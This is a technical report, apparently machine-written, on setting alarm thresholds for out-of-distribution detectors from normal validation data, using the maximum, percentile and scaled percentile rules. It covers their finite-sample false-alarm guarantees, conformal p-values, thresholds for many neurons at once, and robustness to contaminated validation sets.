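# Setting activation thresholds for out-of-distribution detection from in-distribution validation data: maximum, percentile and scaled percentile

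## What an activation threshold does, and three ways to set one from normal data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that do not belong to the population a neural network is meant to handle. Inputs that do belong are called in-distribution, or normal. OOD detection is necessary because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes. *DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, that labels pictures of house numbers as dogs, birds and airplanes with nearly 100% certainty.

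Many detectors use the network's hidden activations. A network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The hidden activations are the numbers between input and output, one from each hidden unit (or neuron) for each input. A researcher can also pick a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted sum of its units, and read off a single number along it. Unfamiliar inputs often produce unusual values in these numbers. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) examined the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a standard image network. They found that the average activation was nearly the same from unit to unit on normal images, while some units spiked far above the rest on OOD images.

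### From activations to an alarm

A detector reduces the activations to a single score for each input. The score can be the activation of one unit or combine thousands of them. *Prototype Fusion* (2026), for example, averages the activations of each class at every hidden layer, measures how closely a new input aligns with the nearest class average, and combines the results across layers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) describes the general method, which is to compute a score s(x) from the network's outputs or inner activations and declare the input OOD if s(x) exceeds a threshold. A higher score therefore means a more abnormal input. Many papers use the opposite convention, and changing the sign of the score converts one to the other.

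A score only ranks inputs until someone chooses the threshold at which the system discards the network's answer and calls a human. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) calls this a "safety-critical design choice", but research has mostly avoided it. The field's main metric, AUROC, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random normal one, which summarizes performance over all thresholds without selecting one. A perfect AUROC means that some threshold separates normal from OOD inputs in the test data, but it doesn't help to find that threshold.

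### Why normal data are often all there is

A developer who has scores from both normal and OOD inputs can set a threshold between them. Benchmark studies can do something like this. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to tune two settings of their detector, ODIN. A hospital or a carmaker can rarely do the same, because "OOD" covers everything that is not normal. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gives the two usual reasons: developers don't know in advance which OOD inputs will appear, or there are too many possibilities to cover.

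Having some OOD examples helps less than one might hope, because the results of tuning depend heavily on which examples are used. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several leading detectors on different OOD sets from a standard benchmark and found that the choice of set could change the detectors' ranking. They propose retraining the network several times with some classes left out and treating those classes as OOD. This needs no outside data, but the retraining takes more compute, and a left-out class from the same dataset is only mildly novel.

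Some stand-ins for real OOD data are easier to get. Sun and colleagues tuned ReAct on images of random noise. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) notes that papers seldom address threshold selection, and uses normal images that the network misclassified. The thresholds set this way were too strict in every test. All of these methods rely on guesses about what OOD inputs will look like. Developers who would rather not guess are left with validation data, meaning normal inputs that they kept out of training.

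### Alarm thresholds, clipping thresholds, and where they sit

"Activation threshold" can mean two different numbers. An alarm threshold is the value above which the detector flags an input. A clipping threshold limits the size of activations but does not flag inputs. The network reduces any activation above this threshold to the threshold value and continues computing.

ReAct uses both a clipping threshold and an alarm threshold. It replaces each activation x in the last hidden layer with min(x, c), where the clipping threshold c is a percentile of the activations on normal data. The network computes its output from the clipped activations, and a formula turns that output into a score. An input is then accepted or flagged by comparing its score with the alarm threshold, which is typically set to accept 95% of normal inputs. On the large image collection ImageNet, Sun and colleagues set c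 at the 90th percentile, which altered a tenth of normal activations and lowered the network's accuracy by a little over one percentage point. An alarm threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores would flag one normal input in ten, so a percentile that works well for clipping is no guide to a good percentile for alarms.

Alarm thresholds also differ in what they apply to. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) gives every neuron in a watched layer its own interval, from the smallest to the largest value seen in training, and issues a warning if any neuron's value falls outside its interval. The full method builds separate intervals for each class and for clusters within a class. One of its options for watching several layers is to give each layer its own monitor and warn if any monitor does. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021)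 instead applies a single threshold to a combined score. It converts the value of each channel, a group of units that apply the same filter across the image, into a p-value, which measures how extreme that value is among normal images. It then merges the p-values within each layer and across layers to produce the score.

This choice changes how many normal inputs a percentile threshold flags. On one combined score, a threshold at the 99th percentile flags 1% of them. Suppose instead that a layer has 512 units, each with a threshold that 1% of normal inputs exceed. If the units were independent, 1 − 0.99^512, or 99.4%, of normal inputs would exceed at least one threshold. Real units tend to rise and fall together, which lowers this figure but still leaves it above 1%. *p-DkNN* (2022), which runs statistical tests layer by layer, includes a correction for this inflation.

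### Two errors, and a trap in the vocabulary

A detector can flag a normal input, which is a false alarm, or let an OOD input through, which is a miss. These are the type I and type II errors of classical statistics, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses those names for monitors of language models. The false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Raising the threshold can only lower both rates, so choosing a threshold means trading false alarms against misses.

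The OOD literature usually counts *normal* inputs as positive, unlike a medical test, where a positive is the disease. A "false positive" is therefore an OOD input that the detector accepted, which is a miss rather than a false alarm. The most common figure of this kind is FPR95, the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. Liang and colleagues report that ODIN cut the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of datasets, which means that it missed fewer OOD inputs while the false alarm rate stayed at 5%.

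*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) departs from this convention by treating OOD as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both definitions in use, along with papers that don't specify which they use. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists studies that cite one another but switch between the two. ODIN's definition is still current, for instance in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), and this report uses it from here on.

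### The three rules

Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the scores of $n$ validation inputs, and let $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(n)}$ be the same scores in increasing order. The detector flags a new input $x$ when $s(x) > t$. The maximum rule sets $t$ at the largest validation score:

$$t_{\max} = s_{(n)}$$

The percentile rule takes a share $q$, such as 0.99, and sets $t$ at the smallest validation score that has at least that share of the scores at or below it:

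$$t_q = s_{(\lceil qn \rceil)}$$

The scaled percentile multiplies this by a fixed factor $k$, such as 1.5:

$$t_{k,q} = k \cdot t_q$$

The percentile rule is the most common in the literature. Geng and colleagues write it as the same quantile with the sign reversed, because low scores mean OOD in their setup. The maximum rule is the special case q = 1. Henzinger and colleagues apply it to each neuron, together with a matching minimum, to form intervals, though they use training data. By construction, the maximum rule flags none of the validation inputs and the 99th percentile flags at most 1% of them. The scaled percentile has no built-in rate, because the number of normal inputs beyond 1.5 times the 99th percentile depends on how quickly the scores thin out. The multiplication also only makes sense for positive scores.

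*Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026), which tries to detect counterfeit prints, uses another rule. It sets the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the scores on authentic validation samples, with a margin of one standard deviation in its fixed-threshold tests. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would flag about 16% of authentic prints, which is a lot for most uses.

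### One bad score in a thousand

If 1,000 validation scores come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance that a score exceeds $t$ is $e^{-t}$. The 99th percentile is where $e^{-t} = 0.01$, so $t = \ln 100$, or about 4.6. Multiplying it by 1.5 gives 6.9. The maximum varies from sample to sample and averages $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/1000$, or about 7.5. A threshold at the percentile would flag 1% of new normal inputs, compared with 0.1% at the scaled percentile and 0.06% at the average maximum. On clean data like this, the scaled percentile and the maximum are close together.

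If a contaminant (an abnormal input, such as a corrupted image) replaces one of the 1,000 validation inputs and scores 30, the maximum jumps to 30. The 99th percentile moves up by at most one place in the sorted list, from the 990th score to the old 991st, which is 0.1 higher on average.

| Rule | Threshold on clean data | Threshold with one score of 30 | OOD input scoring 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 7.5 | 30 | missed |
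| 99th percentile | 4.6 | at most about 4.7 | flagged |
| 1.5 × 99th percentile | 6.9 | at most about 7.1 | flagged |

Before the replacement, all three rules would have flagged an input scoring 10. Afterwards, only the maximum rule misses it, along with every other input scoring up to 30. The size of the bad score doesn't affect the percentile, which would have moved by the same 0.1 if the score had been 3,000. However, one bad input in 1,000 is light contamination. Ten scores lie above the 99th percentile, and heavier contamination can fill all ten places and distort the percentile too.

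The example doesn't prove that the maximum is the wrong choice, because we can't tell from the score of 30 alone whether it came from a rare but normal input. If it did, the maximum rule is right to let such inputs pass, and the other two rules will raise a false alarm each time one appears.

### What normal data cannot reveal

Validation scores are a sample of normal behavior, so we can use them to set the false alarm rate, with a precision that depends on the sample size. Whichever rule we choose, we cannot use them to estimate the detection rate, because they contain no information about how OOD inputs score. The same 1,000 validation scores, and the same threshold of 4.6, are compatible with very different detection rates. If every OOD input scores above 10, the detector catches all of them. If OOD scores follow the same exponential distribution as normal ones, it catches 1%, the same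 as flagging 1% of inputs at random.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set ODIN's threshold from CIFAR-10 scores so that the detector flagged 5% of normal images, then ran it on three OOD datasets. It missed 4.3% of the images from TinyImageNet (assorted objects), 11.4% of those from LSUN (scenes) and 50.9% of those from SVHN (house numbers). A second detector, SNGP, set to the same 5% false alarm rate, missed 14.1%, 5.0% and just under 5.0%, respectively. SVHN was the hardest of the three datasets for ODIN but the easiest for SNGP, and no one could have predicted this from the CIFAR-10 scores.

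Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that for practically any score there are OOD distributions on which the detection rate only equals the false alarm rate, at every threshold. Such distributions exist because a score reduces a complicated input to one number, so many inputs share the same score. Moving probability among inputs that share a score produces a new distribution of inputs with exactly the same distribution of scores as the original.

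Real OOD inputs are often easier to detect than inputs from such contrived distributions, though the SVHN result came from ordinary photographs of house numbers. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) works out which conditions make detection learnable. If a known minimum distance separates normal and OOD inputs, a detector can learn the boundary from normal data alone, given enough of it. A guarantee that the two never overlap is not sufficient. But the minimum distance is an assumption about OOD inputs, and a validation set without any OOD inputs cannot confirm it.

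The alarm rate after deployment does not show how many inputs a detector misses. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) analyzes monitors that keep adjusting their threshold to hold the alarm rate at a target, and finds that a slow fault resembling harmless drift can go undetected while the alarm rate stays exactly on target. Measuring misses requires labels, so in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024), people check a random fraction of the inputs that the detector accepted.

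Even the false alarm rate holds only if normal inputs in deployment resemble the validation data. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) shows that a single shared threshold produces very different false alarm rates for different classes, so a change in the mix of classes shifts the overall rate even when every input is still normal. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that, for activation monitors on language-model agents, a larger calibration set can support a stricter threshold but cannot guarantee that deployment inputs will resemble the calibration data.

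## Probability theory: what the maximum and a percentile guarantee on clean data

If the n validation scores and the score of a new normal input are independent draws from one continuous distribution, we can calculate exactly how well the maximum and the percentile control the false alarm rate. Continuity rules out ties. The results hold whatever the distribution's shape, so they are useful for hidden activations, few of which follow a standard distribution.

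### Where a new normal input lands

Add the new score to the n validation scores and sort all n + 1 of them. Nothing distinguishes the new score from the others, so it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions. It exceeds the r-th smallest validation score if it takes one of the top n + 1 − r positions. Therefore

$$P\big(s_{\text{new}} > s_{(r)}\big) = \frac{n+1-r}{n+1}$$

For the maximum, r = n, so a new normal input exceeds the threshold with probability 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 validation inputs the false alarm rate averages 1 in 1,001, so a system that processes a million normal inputs a day would raise about 1,000 false alarms daily. With 10,000 validation inputs the threshold is higher, the false alarm rate is about a tenth as large, and the detector misses more out-of-distribution inputs. The sample size determines the rate under the maximum rule, whereas the developer chooses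 it under the percentile rule. More data then only bring the actual rate closer to the chosen one.

The plain percentile is slightly too low. The 99th percentile of 1,000 scores is the 990th, which a new normal input exceeds with probability 11/1,001, or 1.1%. With 100 scores it is the 99th, and the probability is 2/101, almost double the intended 1%. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, gives the standard correction. For a target false alarm rate α, use the score at position

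$$r = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

For α = 1%, the threshold is the 991st of 1,000 scores, with an average rate of 10/1,001. With 100 scores, it is the 100th, the maximum. With fewer than 99 scores, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, because even the maximum is too low to hold the average rate at 1%.

The scaled percentile has no such formula, because its rate depends on the shape of the tail.

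### One validation set instead of the average

These probabilities are averages over all the validation sets a developer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, object that this is a weak guarantee for someone who has only one dataset and will use it for every future input, because the probability for that dataset may be higher or lower than the average.

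To see how far a single set can be off, let F(t) be the share of normal inputs that score at or below t. The true coverage of a threshold t, meaning the share of normal inputs that the detector accepts, is F(t), and the true false alarm rate is 1 − F(t). If s is a random normal score, F(s) is uniform between 0 and 1: a tenth of normal inputs lie in the lowest tenth of the population, and so on. The coverage F(s₍ᵣ₎) is therefore the r-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. For it to equal u, one number must land at u, r − 1 numbers below it and n − r above it, so its density is proportional to

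$$u^{\,r-1}(1-u)^{\,n-r}$$

This is the Beta(r, n + 1 − r) distribution. Its mean is r/(n + 1), which agrees with the rank argument, and we can also calculate its spread. The table gives the results for 1,000 validation inputs.

| Threshold | Average false alarm rate | Range in 90% of validation sets | Chance that the rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990th score (99th percentile) | 1.10% | 0.62% to 1.69% | 58% |
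| 991st score (corrected 99th percentile) | 1.00% | 0.54% to 1.57% | 46% |
| 996th score (fifth largest) | 0.50% | 0.20% to 0.91% | 3% |
| 1,000th score (maximum) | 0.10% | 0.005% to 0.30% | 0.004% |

The corrected percentile gives a rate that averages 1%, but nearly half of developers who use it end up above 1%, though rarely far above. The upper end of the range is about three times the lower end for the percentile and about sixty times for the maximum. Bates and colleagues note that the relative spread shrinks roughly as 1/√(nα), where nα is the expected number of validation scores above the threshold. Ten scores above the threshold give a spread of about a third of the rate. The maximum is set by a single score, however many inputs the developer collects, so its relative spread stays near 100%.

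This also explains a discrepancy in the earlier example with exponential scores. A threshold at the average maximum, 7.5, flags 0.06% of normal inputs, but the average false alarm rate of the maximum rule is 0.1%. Validation sets with an unusually low maximum have much higher false alarm rates and pull the average up.

Adding validation data helps only slowly at strict thresholds. With 1,600 validation inputs and a target of 1%, about 3% of validation sets still produce a true rate above 1.5%. The exact distribution also gives a much tighter bound than a general-purpose inequality. Vovk (2012) derives both kinds of bound in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*. For 1,000 inputs and a 1% target, the simpler bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 4.9%, while the exact Beta distribution lowers that limit to 1.6%.

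### Wilks and the number of inputs needed

Samuel Wilks derived this kind of guarantee in a 1941 paper on sample sizes for setting tolerance limits. A tolerance limit is a bound that covers at least a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. Wilks studied plain measurements, but Hulsman explains that the main result applies to any score. The coverage of a limit taken from the sorted sample depends only on the limit's rank and the sample size. Later statisticians extended the result to distributions with ties, for which the coverage is at least as high as the Beta distribution implies.

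For the maximum, the calculation takes one line. Consider the value that a share ε of normal inputs exceeds. The true false alarm rate is greater than ε only if all n validation scores fell below that value, and each does so with probability 1 − ε:

$$P(\text{false alarm rate} > \varepsilon) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For 95% confidence, (1 − ε)^n must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε). That is 59 validation inputs for a false-positive rate below 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The required n is roughly 3/ε.

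Nuclear engineers rely heavily on the figure of 59 because each of their "inputs" is a computationally demanding simulation of a reactor accident. In *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU*, Hallee (2019) tested how close the resulting limit comes to its target. He drew 59 values from a standard normal distribution, took the largest, and repeated this 10,000 times. The target was the 95th percentile, 1.645, but the average maximum was 2.313, close to the 99th percentile. With so few values, a limit that is very likely to exceed the target usually exceeds it by a lot.

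A larger sample allows a lower threshold at the same confidence. According to Hallee, 95% confidence in a rate below 5% requires 93 samples if the threshold is the second-largest value, 124 if it is the third-largest and 153 if it is the fourth-largest. For a rate below 1%, the numbers are 473, 628 and 773, and the fifth-largest value requires 913. The fourth-largest of 153 bell-curve values averaged 1.989, which is nearer to the target than 2.313, and Hallee recommended that version for the reactor in question. A developer with 1,000 validation inputs who wants 95% confidence in a false alarm rate below 1% can therefore use the fifth-largest score, or the 99.6th percentile. The maximum would also meet this requirement, but it would set the threshold higher than necessary and miss more OOD inputs.

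Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, criticize the use of the maximum for its instability. They drew 1,000 samples of 58 values from a skewed (lognormal) distribution whose 95th percentile is 27.73. The largest value exceeded 27.73 in 949 samples, close to the roughly 950 predicted by Wilks's formula, but the maxima ranged from 22.62 to 132.27. Used as an alarm threshold, the lowest maximum would flag about 11% of normal inputs and the highest about one in a million. Pál and Makai therefore call for a larger safety margin. The wide range is consistent with Wilks's formula, which limits how often the false alarm rate is too high but not how low it can fall. An unnecessarily high limit only adds expense in reactor safety, but in an OOD detector it causes missed detections, because a threshold of 132 lets through everything that scores between 30 and 132.

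### Conformal p-values

Much recent work on outlier detection uses conformal p-values, which look like a different method but lead to the same thresholds. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, define the p-value of a new input x as

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where the numerator counts the validation scores at least as high as the new one, plus one. The detector flags x when p(x) ≤ α. If four of 1,000 validation inputs score higher than x, for instance, the p-value is 5/1,001, or about 0.005, and a detector with α = 1% flags x.

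The condition p(x) ≤ α means that fewer than ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ validation scores reach s(x), so s(x) exceeds the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th largest validation score. With 1,000 inputs and α = 1%, that is the tenth largest score, or the 991st from the bottom, which is the corrected percentile. Vovk obtains the same rule for a spam filter, which treats a message as spam if its score exceeds the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th largest score among legitimate emails. The maximum rule corresponds to α = 1/(n + 1).

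No input can have a p-value below 1/(n + 1), however extreme it is, because the "plus one" counts the new input itself. A normal input scores higher than all n validation inputs with probability 1/(n + 1), so a lower p-value in this case would overstate the evidence. Geng and colleagues omit this correction and use the share of validation scores that are at least as extreme, so an input beyond all of them gets a p-value of zero. With 1,000 validation inputs, one normal input in 1,001 gets a p-value of zero. A developer who wants an average false alarm rate below 1/(n + 1) must collect more data or assume something about the tail beyond the largest score.

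With continuous scores, the rule's average false alarm rate lies between α − 1/(n + 1) and α. Bashari and colleagues add that a little random noise removes any ties. This guarantee is still an average over validation sets, so Bates and colleagues develop a stricter p-value whose guarantee holds for at least a chosen share of validation sets, such as 90%, and at every threshold simultaneously. Covering every threshold matters when a developer looks at the validation scores before choosing one. A developer who commits in advance to the maximum of 1,000 scores can be 90% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.23%. Under the bound that allows the threshold to be chosen afterwards, the figure is 0.46%, about double.

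Because every p-value comes from the same validation set, an unlucky set shifts the p-values of all future inputs in the same direction. This hardly matters for single inputs, but it can make a test that pools many of them unreliable, such as a check of whether a whole day's traffic has changed. Bates and colleagues analyze Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of a batch into one statistic. With three test inputs for every validation input and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate in large samples averages 20.5% and exceeds about 72% for a tenth of validation sets. They also derive corrected versions of the test.

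### Hundreds of neurons at once

So far each input has had one score. Using a separate threshold for each neuron raises the combined false alarm rate, as the earlier example of 512 neurons at the 99th percentile showed. Another example also has 512 neurons, but sets each threshold at the neuron's largest value among 10,000 validation inputs.

A new normal input exceeds any given neuron's maximum over the 10,000 validation inputs with probability 1/10,001. It causes a false alarm if it exceeds the maximum of at least one of the 512 neurons. At most 512 of the 10,001 inputs have the highest value for some neuron, and the new input is as likely as any other to be one of them, so the average false alarm rate is at most 512/10,001, or 5.1%. If the neurons are independent, the rate is 1 − (10,000/10,001)^512, or 5.0%. If all neurons rank the inputs in the same order, one input has the highest value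 for every neuron and the rate is 0.01%. Monitors that also set a lower limit for each neuron, like the intervals of Henzinger and colleagues, have 1,024 limits and a rate of up to about 10%.

Even on perfectly clean data, setting a separate percentile threshold for each neuron flags far more normal inputs than using the maximum. With each threshold at the 99.9th percentile instead of the 99th, a detector with 512 independent neurons still flags 1 − 0.999^512 of normal inputs, or about 40%. Without the small-sample correction, the figure is 43%.

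Stricter percentiles could compensate. Splitting an overall false alarm rate of 1% equally among 512 neurons leaves about 0.002% for each. Since no conformal p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), this takes at least 51,199 validation inputs. Geng and colleagues face a smaller version of the problem, with one p-value from each of seven networks. They use a multiple-testing correction that estimates for how many of the networks the input is normal, and in their experiments the false alarm rate stays near its target.

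A simpler solution is to combine the neurons before setting a threshold. Let aⱼ(x) be the activation of neuron j, and let μⱼ and σⱼ be its mean and standard deviation on training data. The largest standardized activation is

$$M(x) = \max_j \frac{a_j(x) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

M is one number per input, so everything above applies to it, however the neurons depend on each other. A threshold at the 99th percentile of M flags 1% of normal inputs on average, and between 0.84% and 1.17% for nine validation sets out of ten. The guarantee still holds when μⱼ and σⱼ come from training data, because it covers any formula that the developer fixes before looking at the validation set.

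| Rule, with 512 neurons and 10,000 inputs | Average rate, independent neurons | Average rate, any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of each neuron | 5.0% | 0.01% to 5.1% |
| Corrected 99.9th percentile of each neuron | 40% | 0.1% to 51% |
| Maximum of M | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Corrected 99th percentile of M | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The drawback of the joint threshold is that every neuron has the same limit in standard deviations. Suppose that 511 neurons follow independent bell curves, while the last one jumps to 20 standard deviations on one in-distribution input in 1,000. About ten of the 10,000 validation inputs will contain such a jump, so the maximum of M is around 20. An OOD input that pushes an ordinary neuron to 8 standard deviations then goes undetected, although that neuron's own maximum would be about 4. The 99th percentile of M would detect it, because the jumps affect only 0.1% of inputs,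 well within the 1% above that percentile, and leave it at about 4.1. The percentile is therefore more sensitive than the maximum when neurons share a threshold, even though the maximum is safer when each neuron has its own.

Developers who prefer separate limits can still measure the combined rate. Pál and Makai point out that limits that hold for each output separately may not hold for all outputs together, and they suggest counting "everything within limits" as a single event. Developers of a neuron monitor can do this by setting the thresholds on one part of the validation data and counting alarms on the rest. Hallee's sample sizes apply here too. If there are no alarms in 299 fresh inputs, or no more than one alarm in 473, developers can be 95% confident that the combined rate is below 1%.

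### What breaks the guarantees

**Reuse of training data.** The rank argument assumes that the new input is interchangeable with the validation inputs. It is not interchangeable with training inputs, because the network has already adapted to those. An extreme case is a score that measures the distance to the nearest training input. Every training input is its own nearest neighbor and scores zero, so a threshold at the training maximum is zero, and the detector flags practically every new input. Most scores are less sensitive than this, but 1/(n + 1) still does not apply to monitors such as those of Henzinger and colleagues, which take their intervals from training data. Developers can make the same mistake with validation data if they use it to pick the best layer or score and then set the threshold on the same inputs.

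Holding out validation data leaves fewer examples for training the network. "Full" conformal prediction avoids the split by including each new input in the fitting process, and it preserves the average guarantee. But according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Bian and Barber proved that this method can have no general guarantee for the dataset in hand. Both guarantees hold with a separate validation set.

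**Correlated samples.** If 10,000 video frames come from 50 drives, they are not independent. If all the frames of a drive had the same score, the validation set would contain 50 distinct values, and a frame from a new drive would exceed the maximum with probability 1/51, or 2%, instead of 0.01%. Real frames vary within a drive, so the actual probability lies between these two figures, but the number of drives is a more realistic sample size than the number of frames. The average guarantee requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the inputs is equally likely. The bounds that Bates and colleagues prove for a single validation set also require independence.

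Normal inputs can change after deployment and raise the false alarm rate. If the exponential scores with mean 1 grow by 20%, the false alarm rate at the original 99th percentile rises from 1% to 2.2%. At the original average maximum, it rises from 0.06% to 0.2%, a smaller increase in absolute terms but a larger one in proportion.

If drift changes only the mix of categories, a separate threshold for each category keeps the false alarm rate steady. Vovk proves this for conformal predictors and advises against using categories with fewer than about 100 examples. Each threshold is then based on a smaller sample, so splitting 1,000 inputs among ten categories raises the maximum rule's average false alarm rate from 0.1% to about 1%. For more general changes in the inputs, Bashari and colleagues point to the weighted conformal prediction of Tibshirani and colleagues, which gives more weight to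 validation inputs that resemble the new population. How well this works depends on how well the developer can estimate the change, which requires data from deployment.

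## Theory and tests with contaminated validation data

The guarantees so far assume that every validation input is normal, but developers rarely know whether this is true. Li, Kang and Kim (2025), in *Beyond Clean Training Data*, say that nearly all OOD detection methods assume clean in-distribution training data and that real datasets rarely meet this condition. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) explains that some anomalies enter the data unnoticed because nobody knows them in advance. Both papers are about training data, but validation data usually come from the same collection and contain the same mistakes. *DQS* (2025), a paper on anomaly detection in time series, notes that such anomalies push the maximum rule's threshold too high, as the single score of 30 did in the earlier example.

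### How many contaminants each rule tolerates

Statisticians measure this sensitivity with the breakdown point, the smallest share of arbitrary values that can move an estimate without limit when added to a good sample. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) restates this definition, which Donoho and Huber gave in 1983. One added value is enough to move the maximum without limit. *When large n is not enough* (2015) explains that the breakdown point of the quantile at level p is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The 99th percentile therefore stays bounded until contaminants fill the whole top 1% of the sample.

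In a finite sample, the exact number of contaminants needed to control the threshold depends on its position in the sorted list of scores. The plain 99th percentile of 1,000 scores has ten scores above it, so it takes eleven high-scoring contaminants for the percentile to be a contaminant's score. The corrected percentile is one place higher, so ten are enough. The scaled percentile fails at the same number as the percentile it multiplies.

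A percentile also moves before it breaks. Suppose a share δ of the validation data consists of contaminants that outscore every normal input, and the target false alarm rate is α. The threshold leaves a share α of all the data above it. Contaminants take up δ of this, which leaves α − δ for normal inputs. Since normal inputs make up 1 − δ of the data, their false alarm rate in a large sample is

$$\frac{\alpha-\delta}{1-\delta}$$

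*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) shows that no other kind of contaminant can push the percentile higher if δ is below α. The table applies the formula to the exponential scores from the earlier example.

| Share of high-scoring contaminants | False alarm rate at the 99th percentile | 99th percentile | 1.5 × 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
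| 0 | 1.0% | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| Above 1% | 0% | a contaminant's score | 1.5 times a contaminant's score |

Contamination adds little error to the percentile up to 0.1%, and most of the error comes from the last few tenths of a percentage point before 1%. Scaling the percentile multiplies this error by the same factor. At 0.9% contamination, the plain percentile still detects an OOD input that scores 10, but the scaled percentile misses it.

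Contamination moves a percentile further when normal scores are sparse around it. The bound that Zhang, Zhang and He derive for this shift is inversely proportional to the density of normal scores there. With exponential scores, 0.1% contamination raises the 99th percentile by 0.10 but the 90th by only 0.009, because scores are about ten times denser around the 90th. A high percentile is more fragile because each contaminant moves it further and fewer contaminants are needed before it falls on a contaminant's score.

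The number of contaminants also varies from one validation set to the next. If 0.5% of the source data are high-scoring contaminants, a set of 1,000 inputs contains five on average, but about 3% of such sets contain ten or more, which is enough for the corrected percentile to fall on a contaminant's score. If the share is 0.8%, 28% of sets contain that many. A larger validation set makes this outcome less likely, provided the contaminated share stays below α.

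Contamination is a bigger problem for the maximum rule when the validation set is larger. If one input in 10,000 is a contaminant, about 10% of validation sets with 1,000 inputs contain at least one, compared with 63% of sets with 10,000. The maximum rule needs many inputs to reach a low false alarm rate on clean data, but each additional input raises the chance of including a contaminant.

### Lemma 2.2: false alarms fall, and so do detections

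Bashari and colleagues work out what contamination does to conformal p-values, which give the same threshold as the corrected percentile. Suppose the validation set holds n₀ normal inputs and n₁ contaminants, n in total, and let t be the corrected percentile threshold for a target rate α. Their Lemma 2.2 limits the probability that a new normal input raises a false alarm:

$$P(s_{\text{new}} > t) \;\le\; \alpha \;-\; \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\Big(1-\alpha-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat F_1(t)\big]\Big)$$

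The fraction n₁/(n₀ + 1) is roughly the number of contaminants per normal input. F̂₁(t) is the share of contaminants that score at or below the threshold, and the expectation E averages it over possible validation sets. The bracket compares this average with 1 − α, the approximate share expected if contaminants scored like normal inputs. If they do, the bracket is close to zero and the false alarm rate stays close to α.

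If more than a share α of the contaminants score above the threshold on average, the bracket is positive and the false alarm rate drops below α. Bashari and colleagues state this condition as E[F̂₁(t)] < 1 − α. The condition is mild because contaminants only have to exceed the threshold more often than the target rate, not outscore all normal inputs. Any useful detector achieves this on inputs it can detect.

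The proof extends the rank argument from clean data. When the new normal score is added to the n validation scores, at most α(n + 1) of the n + 1 scores can rank high enough to count as alarms, and contaminants take some of those places. The new score is equally likely to be any of the n₀ + 1 normal scores, so its chance of an alarm is at most the number of remaining places divided by n₀ + 1. Rearranging gives the lemma.

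If a validation set contains 990 normal inputs and ten contaminants that outscore them all, a target of 2% puts the threshold at the 981st lowest of the 1,000 scores. When a new normal input is added, 20 of the 1,001 scores rank above position 981. Ten of these belong to contaminants and ten to normal inputs, so the false alarm rate is 10/991, or 1.01%. No contaminant lies below the threshold, so F̂₁(t) is zero and the lemma's bound is 2% − (10/991) × 98%, which also rounds to 1.01%.

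The higher threshold halves the number of false alarms, but it also makes the detector miss more OOD inputs. If the normal scores are exponentially distributed, the threshold averages 4.6, whereas the 990 normal inputs alone would have put it at 4.0. The detector now misses OOD inputs that score between these two values.

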